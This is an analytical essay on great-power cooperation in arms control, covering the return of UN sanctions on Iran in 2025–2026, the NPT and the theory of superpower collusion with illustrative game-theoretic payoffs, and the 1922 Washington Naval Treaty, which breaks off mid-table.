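On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA. Just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said was enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, thought Iran had probably moved the uranium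 to tunnels at Esfahan, whose entrance the Americans then struck.

The Europeans had until 18 October 2025 to use snapback, because most of Resolution 2231 was due to expire that day. They sent the Council their notification on 28 August. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), their main charge was that Iran had stockpiled more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. That limit was 300 kilograms of a uranium compound, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

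Iran made a partial concession on 9 September, when its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed with Grossi in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The Europeans found the agreement too vague because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. Araghchi later said that he and France had made progress on a compromise, but that France could not get American approval for it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the French ambassador said that Iran had refused even minimal steps.

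On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which South Korea, as president, had put forward as the snapback process required. On 26 September it voted on a proposal by Russia and China to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 for six months. Each draft won four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. Both were five votes short of the nine needed, so they would have failed even without British, French and American vetoes. Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

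### Two readings of Resolution 2231

Western governments argue that snapback restored the old resolutions. In the debate reported in Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, the British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, said that snapback needed only a notification from a participant that believed another was in serious breach. The E3 sent one, and the Council did not vote to continue relief, so the old resolutions came back. On their reading, these resolutions stayed in force after 18 October because paragraph 9 of Resolution 2231 cancels the expiry if snapback has already taken place. The UN Secretariat shares this view and restored the sanctions committee's website and list.

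Russia, China and Iran answer that the notification was void. They say the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions for good, along with the Council's role in Iran's nuclear programme. Sedehi sets out their reasons in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. One is that the E3 started the deal's dispute procedure in 2020 but never completed it. That procedure allowed 15 days for a joint commission, 15 for foreign ministers, 15 for an advisory board and five more for the commission to consider the board's opinion. Another is that the E3 had failed to deliver the promised trade and had kept sanctions of their own, so under the clean hands doctrine they could not claim rights under a deal they were breaking. Iran also accused them of bad faith for going ahead after the Cairo agreement.

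On the wording, the Europeans seem to have the better case. The objection about skipped steps has some force, because the deal is annexed to the resolution and describes a complaint to the Council as the last stage of the dispute procedure. The E3 had themselves used this argument when they rejected Iran's reasons for exceeding the limits. But in paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures, and paragraph 11 does not require them to have done so. The clean hands argument looks weaker. The International Court of Justice has been wary of the doctrine, as Sedehi notes, and if any earlier breach cancelled the right to complain, hardly anyone could have used snapback after 2018.

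No court has ruled on the matter. In practice the Council decides it by voting. This has helped the Europeans on procedural questions, where nobody has a veto, and Russia and China on nearly everything else.

### Sanctions without enforcement

Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it did not protect the many smaller decisions that keep sanctions working. The sanctions committee includes all fifteen Council members and acts by consensus, so any one member can block it. The experts who investigate violations need the committee's approval to start work and a Council resolution to continue beyond their term.

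Russia and China used each of these openings. By June 2026 the committee had approved neither an American proposal to update its list of sanctioned people and companies nor the eight candidates for the expert panel, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It had dealt with 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze because nobody formally objected, though Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee. They also blocked its reports to the Council. When the United States in March and Colombia in June called meetings about the committee, Russia demanded a procedural vote each time on whether to hold the meeting. It lost both votes 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

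By then a second, larger war had begun. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at states across the region. A ceasefire on 7 April mostly held at first, while Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Talks on a settlement covering the nuclear programme failed. By early September the two sides were exchanging strikes again, with the United States destroying five Iranian tankers and Iran hitting American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

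On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted against, along with Niger. The board cited Iran's refusal to cooperate with inspectors, who had been unable to check its highly enriched uranium for more than a year. Iran blamed the loss of access on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), and its ambassador to the agency said that safe visits to the bombed sites were "materially impossible". Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. Within six months of the 2006 referral, the Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes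 any Council action this time as unlikely.

Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate, with 11 Council members voting in favour and two abstaining. The panel had never had any members, because the Council could not reach the consensus needed to appoint those the Secretary-General had proposed (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Snapback thus failed the test that the analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu had set in September 2025, when he told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge it by whether the Western powers could get such a panel working.

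The sanctions remain in force for every government that accepts the Western reading. They freeze Iranian assets, prohibit arms sales and forbid Iran to enrich uranium. The committee has no expiry date, and the American delegation said it would now focus on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated, according to Anadolu Agency. Both steps require Russian and Chinese consent. One alternative is a monitoring team outside the UN. As a precedent, Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) cites the team that the United States and its partners set up for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot oblige Russia or China to act on it.

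### What had changed

Russia and China voted for every sanctions resolution on Iran between 2006 and 2010, but by 2026 they denied that any of them still applied. Perhaps they had stopped caring whether Iran got a nuclear weapon, or perhaps they still preferred that it not have one but now cared more about other things.

Their public positions fit the second explanation better. Neither has defended an Iranian right to nuclear weapons. The draft they proposed in September 2025 encouraged Iran to keep working with the IAEA. In the Council meeting of March 2026, China's delegate argued that the 2015 deal had shown how strict inspections could keep Iran's programme peaceful (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). But public statements commit them to little, and both governments have reasons to sound responsible.

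Their other interests changed more visibly. In 2010 Russia was trying to improve relations with Washington and gave up an arms sale to Iran that the resolution did not clearly forbid. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it bought Iranian drones for the war. The United States says that Russia has since acquired Iranian ballistic missiles and that it sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, an accusation repeated in an editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Restored sanctions would prohibit this trade, and the experts would have reported on it. China, meanwhile, had come to buy most of Iran's oil, often at a discount, and did not want to help an American campaign of economic pressure partly aimed at Chinese companies.

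American conduct also weakened the case for cooperating. Russia and China had helped negotiate a deal that worked, and the United States left it. China's delegate complained in March that the United States had twice joined Israel in attacking Iran while negotiations were under way. Russia and China had supported sanctions partly as an alternative to war, and helping to enforce them no longer served that purpose once the United States had gone to war anyway. The Trump administration would reply that it wanted a non-nuclear Iran more than anyone and that the deal only postponed the danger. But Iran had far more enriched uranium in 2025 than when the United States withdrew.

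A sceptic could argue that the change was smaller than it looks, because Russia and China never gave up much to stop Iran. They protected Bushehr and the oil trade from the UN sanctions, and in May 2010, weeks before the vote on Resolution 1929, Washington lifted its own sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. On this view, their interest in stopping Iran was always modest, and by 2025 they had more to lose by acting on it. This is probably right about China and partly right about Russia. It also makes the lesson for other agreements worse, because it means a concert can fail even if no member changes its mind about the weapon. A shared American and Chinese fear of powerful AI would likewise have to compete with trade, Taiwan and other disputes between the two governments.

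An Iranian attempt to build a bomb would be the clearest test of whether the shared interest survives. Russia and China might then join the other powers again, as they did in 2006. But inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium since June 2025, so the powers might learn of an attempt too late to act.

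## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: rivals who kept others out

Iran ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union had written most of it together while American troops in Vietnam were fighting an army that Moscow supplied. About 190 states now belong to the treaty. Unlike in the arrangements for Syria and Iran, the great powers also promise to limit themselves.

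### Two classes of state

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). They are also the permanent members of the Security Council, but the match is partly a coincidence. In 1967 the government in Taiwan still held China's seat, and neither Beijing nor Paris joined the NPT until 1992. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Changing the definition would take an amendment, which any of the five can block.

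| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Give nobody nuclear weapons, and help no non-nuclear-weapon state to make them | The five | Nobody |
| II | Neither make nor acquire nuclear weapons | Everyone else | The IAEA, through Article III |
| III | Accept safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all nuclear material in peaceful use | Everyone else | The IAEA |
| III | Export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | All parties | The IAEA, in the receiving country |
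| VI | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All parties | Nobody |

In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy (Mattelaer et al., 2026). The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to IAEA inspection, but no international inspector counts their warheads.

Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no limit on warheads and no deadline. The first American and Soviet drafts had no such article and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for a binding commitment, and some wanted a list of specific measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests, but the superpowers accepted only a duty to negotiate.

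### Why two enemies colluded

Diplomats usually describe the NPT as a grand bargain in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and eventual disarmament. Critics describe it as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that both accounts are incomplete and used a game-theoretic model to combine them.

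In their theory, most states would rather go without nuclear weapons than live in a world full of nuclear-armed states, and they comply voluntarily as long as they expect others to comply. A few states want nuclear weapons regardless, and if they get them the rest may reconsider, so someone has to coerce those few. The superpowers can manage this only because so few states need coercing.

Each superpower also had to be sure that the other would not exploit its efforts. Until well into the 1960s, both saw advantages in selective proliferation, letting certain friends have the bomb while denying it to enemies. Coe explained in a roundtable with Saunders and colleagues (2019) that this could not last because if Washington armed its friends, Moscow would arm its own. Neither would gain much on the other, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed protection. Coe and Vaynman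 thought the superpowers learned this from experience, as France defied Washington within NATO and China broke with Moscow.

An example shows why the arrangement needs two enforcers, using invented numbers rather than figures from Coe and Vaynman's model. Suppose each superpower gains 4 if a state is stopped from getting the bomb, but those applying the necessary pressure lose 6 in total. A superpower that acts alone gets 4 − 6 = −2, so it does nothing. If the two share the loss equally, each gets 4 − 3 = 1.

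| | Soviet Union applies pressure | Soviet Union stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **United States applies pressure** | US 1, USSR 1 | US −2, USSR 4 |
| **United States stays out** | US 4, USSR −2 | US 0, USSR 0 |

Each superpower would do best by free-riding, or staying out while the other bears the full burden of 6. If both try this, neither applies pressure and the target gets its bomb. Colluding can become the better choice if similar cases keep coming up. Suppose one betrayal ends the cooperation for good, and each future case counts for a fraction *d* of the one before it. Colluding every time is then worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, or 1/(1 − *d*), while free-riding is worth 4 once and nothing afterwards. Colluding is better only if *d* is more than three-quarters, so both sides have to care a good deal about the future.

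A superpower can also court the target. Suppose the Soviet Union secretly sells it arms and a reactor, and gains a client worth 2. The pressure fails, the United States loses 3, and the Soviet Union gets 2 instead of the 1 it would have had from colluding. Courting is probably a greater danger than free-riding. A free-rider gains only if its partner carries the pressure through at a loss, which a partner that notices will refuse to do, whereas a superpower that courts the target gains a client whatever its partner does.

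The number of difficult states also matters. If each superpower has 30 units of resources, and stopping a state takes 3 units from each superpower, they can stop ten states. That is enough if only ten need stopping, but not if fifty do.

The payoffs in the table are ordered as in Robert Jervis's Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating to deny outsiders a weapon can therefore be harder than it looked in the Syrian case, where each member mostly wanted the outcome anyway. But, as with the sanctions on Iran, a partner's cheating harms a superpower's security much less here than it would if both were cutting their own forces.

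### The evidence for collusion

The treaty's negotiation fits the theory well. For years the main obstacle was the Multilateral Force, an American proposal for a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. Moscow refused to accept any treaty that permitted it. By the end of 1966 the two governments had largely settled the wording of Article I. Washington gave up the fleet, and Moscow tolerated American nuclear weapons on allied soil as long as Americans controlled them. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which they co-chaired. Both then used threats and rewards to get reluctant clients to sign.

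According to a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Coe and Vaynman preferred the term "collusion" to "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense. The Cold War record could therefore be an awkward model for a public agreement.

To test their theory more broadly, Coe and Vaynman compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or to comply with it. If the theory is right, both superpowers should have opposed such states, including their own allies, and neither should have helped them. They found support for these predictions. Summarising the results in the discussion with Saunders and colleagues, Coe said that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation to any state, including some that never started a weapons programme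 but that Washington suspected of being interested or capable. Coe and Vaynman also document that the superpowers withheld assistance and reassurance from states that wanted the bomb.

In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that Soviet satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, the United States and its allies put pressure on South Africa, and South Africa closed the site. Neither rival would have got the site closed alone, because the Soviet Union had no influence over South Africa and the United States had missed the preparations. South Africa still went on to build six bombs, which it later dismantled.

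In 1974 India tested a nuclear device it had made using a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, then began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for sales. France took part although it was outside the NPT. Their arrangement, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made it harder for a buyer who disliked one seller's conditions to get better ones from another.

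Coe and Vaynman concluded that the NPT and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. The number of nuclear-armed countries is at least consistent with their conclusion. Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963, when President John F. Kennedy warned of many more to come. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only five others have them today, although dozens could build them. But alliances also helped limit proliferation, since countries such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection.

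### Parity and West Germany

Coe and Vaynman's data show that the superpowers often acted together, but other theories could explain why. In the forum that Maddux and Macdonald introduced, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubted that trouble with France and China had caused the change. He put more weight on strategic parity, the point at which the Soviet Union could do as much damage to the United States as the United States could do to it.

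In the late 1950s Soviet forces could do little damage to American territory, so the United States could accept the risk of stationing missiles in Europe and sharing some control over them to keep its allies loyal. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, every additional country with a say in launching nuclear weapons became a danger to Americans. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made the danger clear to both governments. Washington now cared more about preventing war than about pleasing allies, and Moscow, which had worried about West Germany all along, saw a treaty as a way to keep the West Germans from getting the bomb. On this view, non-proliferation was partly a by-product of the superpowers' wish to stabilise Europe.

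According to research by Balazs Szalontai, cited by Nuti, Moscow resented Indian criticism of the NPT in the late 1960s because it might encourage West Germany to hold out too. A Soviet diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German bomb could lead to a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany had committed itself to the treaty, and a nuclear India could help to balance China.

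India is a real problem for the collusion theory because it refused to join, tested a device and escaped Soviet pressure. The dates, however, do not settle what changed American policy. Coe points out that the Kennedy administration began discouraging allies from building nuclear weapons in 1961, after France's first test but before China's. Washington may have learned from the French case, but 1961 was also the year of the Berlin crisis. The explanations are partly compatible. Parity and West Germany may explain why the superpowers wanted a treaty when they did, while the collusion theory better explains how they made other states comply.

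*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, reports Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting proliferation. Boudreaux thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean.

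But parity was not necessary to keep the NPT going. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of how the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, finds that non-proliferation became stronger when the Soviet Union collapsed. Reluctant states lost the chance to evade pressure that they had when there were two superpowers. That fits the cost-sharing example, where a superpower strong enough to bring the cost below 4 would no longer need a partner. Today there are three large nuclear powers, so neither two-sided parity nor a single enforcer describes the situation well.

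### Israel, Pakistan and North Korea

The United States tried to stop Israel from building nuclear weapons but would not risk their relationship. In 1968 some officials wanted to make the sale of F-4 Phantom jets conditional on Israel's signing the NPT, but President Lyndon Johnson overruled them. By 1969 Israel probably had the bomb. President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir then reached a secret understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and the United States stopped asking Israel to sign the treaty.

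Pakistan comes closer to a natural experiment, because American priorities changed twice while Pakistan kept working on its bomb.

| Date | Event | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Washington concludes that Pakistan is secretly building an enrichment plant | Cuts off most aid |
| December 1979 | Soviet troops invade Afghanistan, next door | Offers aid again within weeks |
| 1981 | Pakistan is the base for the Afghan resistance | Begins a package worth $3.2 billion |
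| February 1989 | The last Soviet troops leave Afghanistan | Aid continues for now |
| October 1990 | President George H. W. Bush declines to certify that Pakistan has no bomb | Cuts off most aid again |

Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said in early 1980 that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would now "set that aside for the time being". China, then outside the NPT, reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

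Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue, in an article discussed in the same forum, that the United States never gave up on non-proliferation in these cases. When it failed to stop its friends from building bombs, it pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and untested to avoid provoking their neighbours. This probably did some good. But US aid to Pakistan stopped, resumed during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and stopped again afterwards, which supports Nuti's conclusion that strategy took priority over non-proliferation when the two conflicted.

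North Korea had no superpower patron that wanted it to have the bomb. The Soviet Union persuaded it to join the NPT in 1985 by promising it reactors. Article X of the treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council unanimously passed every round of sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017.

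The limits of Chinese and Russian support for sanctions on North Korea became clearer later. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Petrovics (2026) notes that China always resisted pressure that might topple the Kim government and send refugees over the border. In 2018 China began calling for sanctions relief. Russia had voted for the sanctions but later courted North Korea, buying its arms for the war in Ukraine and, according to Petrovics, supporting its space programme in return.

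In the Israeli and Pakistani cases, the would-be enforcer needed the target as an ally. China feared North Korea's collapse more than its bomb, and Russia came to need North Korean weapons. As with Iran, governments could let proliferation happen without wanting it. The Soviet Union could at least expect Washington to notice if it armed a client and to respond by arming one of its own. Russia may now think that threat matters less than a supply of artillery shells.

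### What Article VI asked of the five

Article VI makes the NPT partly a treaty of mutual restraint, but the restraint is weak. The five nuclear-weapon states promise only to negotiate in good faith about limiting their arsenals. No one can measure good faith, and no institution has the power to rule that a nuclear-weapon state lacks it. Any of the five could veto a Security Council attempt to do so.

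The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament includes concluding the negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states. Only three had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases against those three, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The president's casting vote broke a tie in the case against Britain.

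The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT entered into force in 1970 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. It has about 12,000 today. Most of the reduction followed agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. Article VI seems to have forced few of the cuts, if any. In *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), the historian Francis Gavin doubts that either superpower took the obligation very seriously.

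Article I restrained the United States and the Soviet Union more. It barred them from giving nuclear weapons to allies, an option both had considered valuable. Each accepted the ban because the other did too, so the restraint was fully mutual, and premise 3 of the argument under test, that the members gave up nothing, is wrong about the NPT. But Article I resembled an export ban, since it did not limit the weapons the two countries could build for themselves.

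In *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka argue that the treaty and the institutions around it have come to serve the great powers, above all the United States. A weaker state without the bomb is easier to threaten or invade, and non-proliferation gave the United States a reason to invade Iraq in 2003. Craig and Ruzicka accept that disarmament was out of reach during the Cold War, because neither superpower would disarm without complete assurance that the other had, and only something like a world government could have provided that assurance. They judge the years after the Cold War more harshly.

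The NPT's original term ran out in 1995, which gave the non-nuclear states their one real chance to enforce Article VI. They could have renewed the treaty for a limited period, or threatened to let it lapse unless the five began serious disarmament. Instead, they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for a statement of principles and a stronger review process. From then on, the five could ignore complaints without putting the treaty at risk.

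Joseph Nye, who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, defended this inequality in 1986. He thought that both a more equal spread of nuclear weapons and total disarmament would make nuclear war more likely. He therefore accepted the inequality under certain conditions, including that the nuclear states kept their weapons for self-defence and took steps to rely on them less. Craig and Ruzicka are right that nobody holds the five to such conditions, but their critique does not quite explain why nearly every non-nuclear state has stayed in the treaty. The collusion theory explains it. Most of these states want their neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons, and leaving the treaty to punish the five would put that at risk.

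The failure to enforce Article VI has therefore weakened the NPT but not destroyed it. At the first review conference, in 1975, the non-nuclear states criticised the superpowers for their lack of progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The NPT review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document.

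*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate obstacle this spring was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it and Iran refused it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious talk about disarmament. The final draft asked them for little more than "constructive dialogue" and would have given the other parties a structured discussion of the five's national reports at the next conference, in 2031.

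The United States, Russia and China spent much of the conference accusing one another. The American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, had argued in February that all five nuclear-weapon states, especially China, had duties under Article VI, according to the Center for Global Security Research (2026). China replied in April that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to pass its own "special and primary responsibilities" to others. Yet Flatoff and Kimball found that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. This cooperation served to protect their own freedom to arm.

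### Whether the superpowers could collude again

Petrovics believes that the United States, Russia and China still share an interest in keeping other states unarmed. If Russia and China protect Iran and North Korea, American allies on Russia's and China's borders may be the next to build bombs. South Korea and Japan already discuss the option, and Poland and Germany have called for the United States to station nuclear weapons further forward. Petrovics adds that tension need not prevent cooperation, since the superpowers concluded the NPT and most of their arms agreements as rivals. The brief recommends starting with hotlines and a one-year extension of the limits in New START, the last treaty on American and Russian arsenals, and then seeking equal caps on particular weapons for all three countries.

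New START expired in February 2026 without the extension. At the review conference, Russia and China urged the United States to keep to the treaty's limits for another year anyway. The United States, Britain and France called for talks among all five nuclear-weapon states, but China said it was not interested.

Recent events support the appeal to self-interest less well than theory does. Russia knew that a nuclear North Korea might lead South Korea to arm itself, but it bought the shells anyway. The shells were useful immediately, whereas a South Korean bomb might never come, or might come after the war in Ukraine, so in terms of the example, *d* had fallen too low.

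Earlier assessments were also pessimistic. Gibbons (2021) observed that the five had met regularly for eleven years to discuss the NPT but had done little together to repair its weaknesses, partly because three or more powers find it harder to agree than two. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) advised American officials to prepare for the few opportunities that might arise. Bell et al. (2023) argued that the United States would have to "pay more" for non-proliferation deals as the foundations of its policy weakened. More demanding deals make partners more necessary, but they also give each partner more reason to leave the burden to others.

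## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: great powers limiting themselves

On 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their own battle fleets. The five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT have never jointly capped their arsenals. Three of the treaty's signatories also agreed to scrap dozens of ships already built or under construction. No inspectors checked compliance, and nobody could punish a government that broke the treaty, but the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936.

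### What the five navies agreed

The treaty mainly concerned capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful weapons of the day. The United States and Japan had started large building programmes during the First World War and continued them afterwards, and Britain felt obliged to keep up. On 12 November 1921, the opening day of the Washington conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers stop building capital ships for ten years, scrap the unfinished ones, and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6.

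The final terms stayed close to this plan. The tonnage limits in the table come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), and the ship counts come from the scrapping lists in the official British version (FCDO, 1924).

| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Finished capital ships to scrap at once | Unfinished ships to give up |
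|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 20 | 4, including planned ships |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 | 6, plus 8 not yet begun |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | None | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | None | None |

No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The powers could not start building any until November 1931, except for two British ships and a few French and Italian ones. After that they could replace old ships on a timetable that would leave the United States and Britain with 15 capital ships each and Japan with 9 by 1942. Each navy had to sink its surplus ships, scrap them or turn them into targets, though it could convert two hulls into large aircraft carriers. Navies could build as many cruisers and other smaller warships as they liked, provided none displaced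 more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches.

The signatories also promised not to build oversized warships for other countries and not to sell or give away their own. This kept them from arming a friendly country with ships they could not keep themselves, much as Article I of the NPT later stopped the superpowers from sharing nuclear weapons.

In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Formosa (now Taiwan) and the Kuriles, but not Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand or the Japanese home islands. Singapore lay just west of the restricted British zone, and Britain later built a large naval base there.

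Each government had to tell the others when it authorised, started and finished a new capital ship or carrier, and how large the ship was. The treaty did not provide for inspections or penalties. From the end of 1934, any power could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice.

### What each power gained

Britain seemed to lose the most, because it accepted equality with the United States despite having the larger fleet. The Japanese delegation put the ratio of the existing British, American and Japanese fleets at 147:100:70.5. But many British ships were ageing, and the Royal Navy could expect to come third if the naval race continued, according to *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an article by the historian Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The treaty also left Britain free to build the cruisers that guarded its long sea routes. France and Italy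 took part too, so Britain would not be the only European power under a limit.

The United States gained equality with the largest navy in the world without having to pay for it. Congress was already resisting the cost of the wartime programme, and a recession had made military spending unpopular. A separate treaty on Pacific possessions ended Britain's alliance with Japan, as Washington had wanted.

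Japan's navy thought it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had made much the same calculation, so they insisted on 60 per cent. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 per cent in return for Article XIX. Without strong bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan early in a war. In December 1921 the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that Japan's foreign minister was willing to yield on the ratio as part of a wider settlement that included fortifications (Warren, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*). American codebreakers were also reading Japanese diplomatic cables, so Hughes had a good idea how far Japan would yield.

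Hughes thought he was giving up little on the fortifications, because he believed Congress would never pay for them in peacetime. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that he was right about Congress and that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. The bargain worked partly because each side valued what it received more than what it gave up.

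Japan also had a financial motive. Its prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on infrastructure and education. Japanese naval leaders disliked the ratio but told Katō that "the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically". Without a treaty, the richer United States might have built a fleet at least twice the size of Japan's, so the 10:6 cap limited the stronger side too.

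France and Italy had war damage to repair and could not afford a naval arms race. When France ratified the treaty, it made clear that it did not accept the ratio as a measure of its maritime interests or as a precedent for smaller ships.

Unlike in Syria or Iran, the members gave up their own weapons. The United States gave up 13 unfinished ships designed to displace about 550,000 tons in total, more than the entire capital fleet the treaty allowed it. One of them, the battleship *Washington*, was about three-quarters finished when the US Navy sank it in weapons tests in 1924.

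Costlow (2022), of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence institute, thinks this sacrifice was smaller than it looks. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to assume there would be no major war for ten years, and it was already cutting its navy. Katō had concluded that Japan could not afford its programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and wanted an excuse to drop it. On this view, the treaty only confirmed decisions that governments had already made. That is partly right, and helps explain why they reached agreement within three months. But a government that cuts its fleet alone has to worry that its rivals will fund more ships. The treaty let each of the three cut with some confidence that the other two would not take advantage.

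### When a deal can hold without inspectors

Nobody could force a navy to comply, so each had to find compliance worthwhile. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman, who had earlier proposed the theory of collusion, used a game-theoretic model to work out when a state would. They began by asking why rivals seldom save the money an arms race takes by agreeing on whatever division of influence it would produce. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

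In the model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. They dispute something worth 1 per round, and the rounds continue indefinitely. In each round, A either offers B a share or takes a costly step such as attacking B or building up its own forces. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to arm in secret. A sees at once if B succeeds, but may miss an attempt that has not yet succeeded. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm, as the naval powers could in 1922.

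The condition for a deal without inspectors uses seven symbols. The values in the last column are invented to show how it works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next round counts compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one round of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | What that round of arming costs B | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A's own intelligence detects an attempt that has not succeeded | varies |
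| W | B's expected value from then on if it becomes newly armed | 14 |
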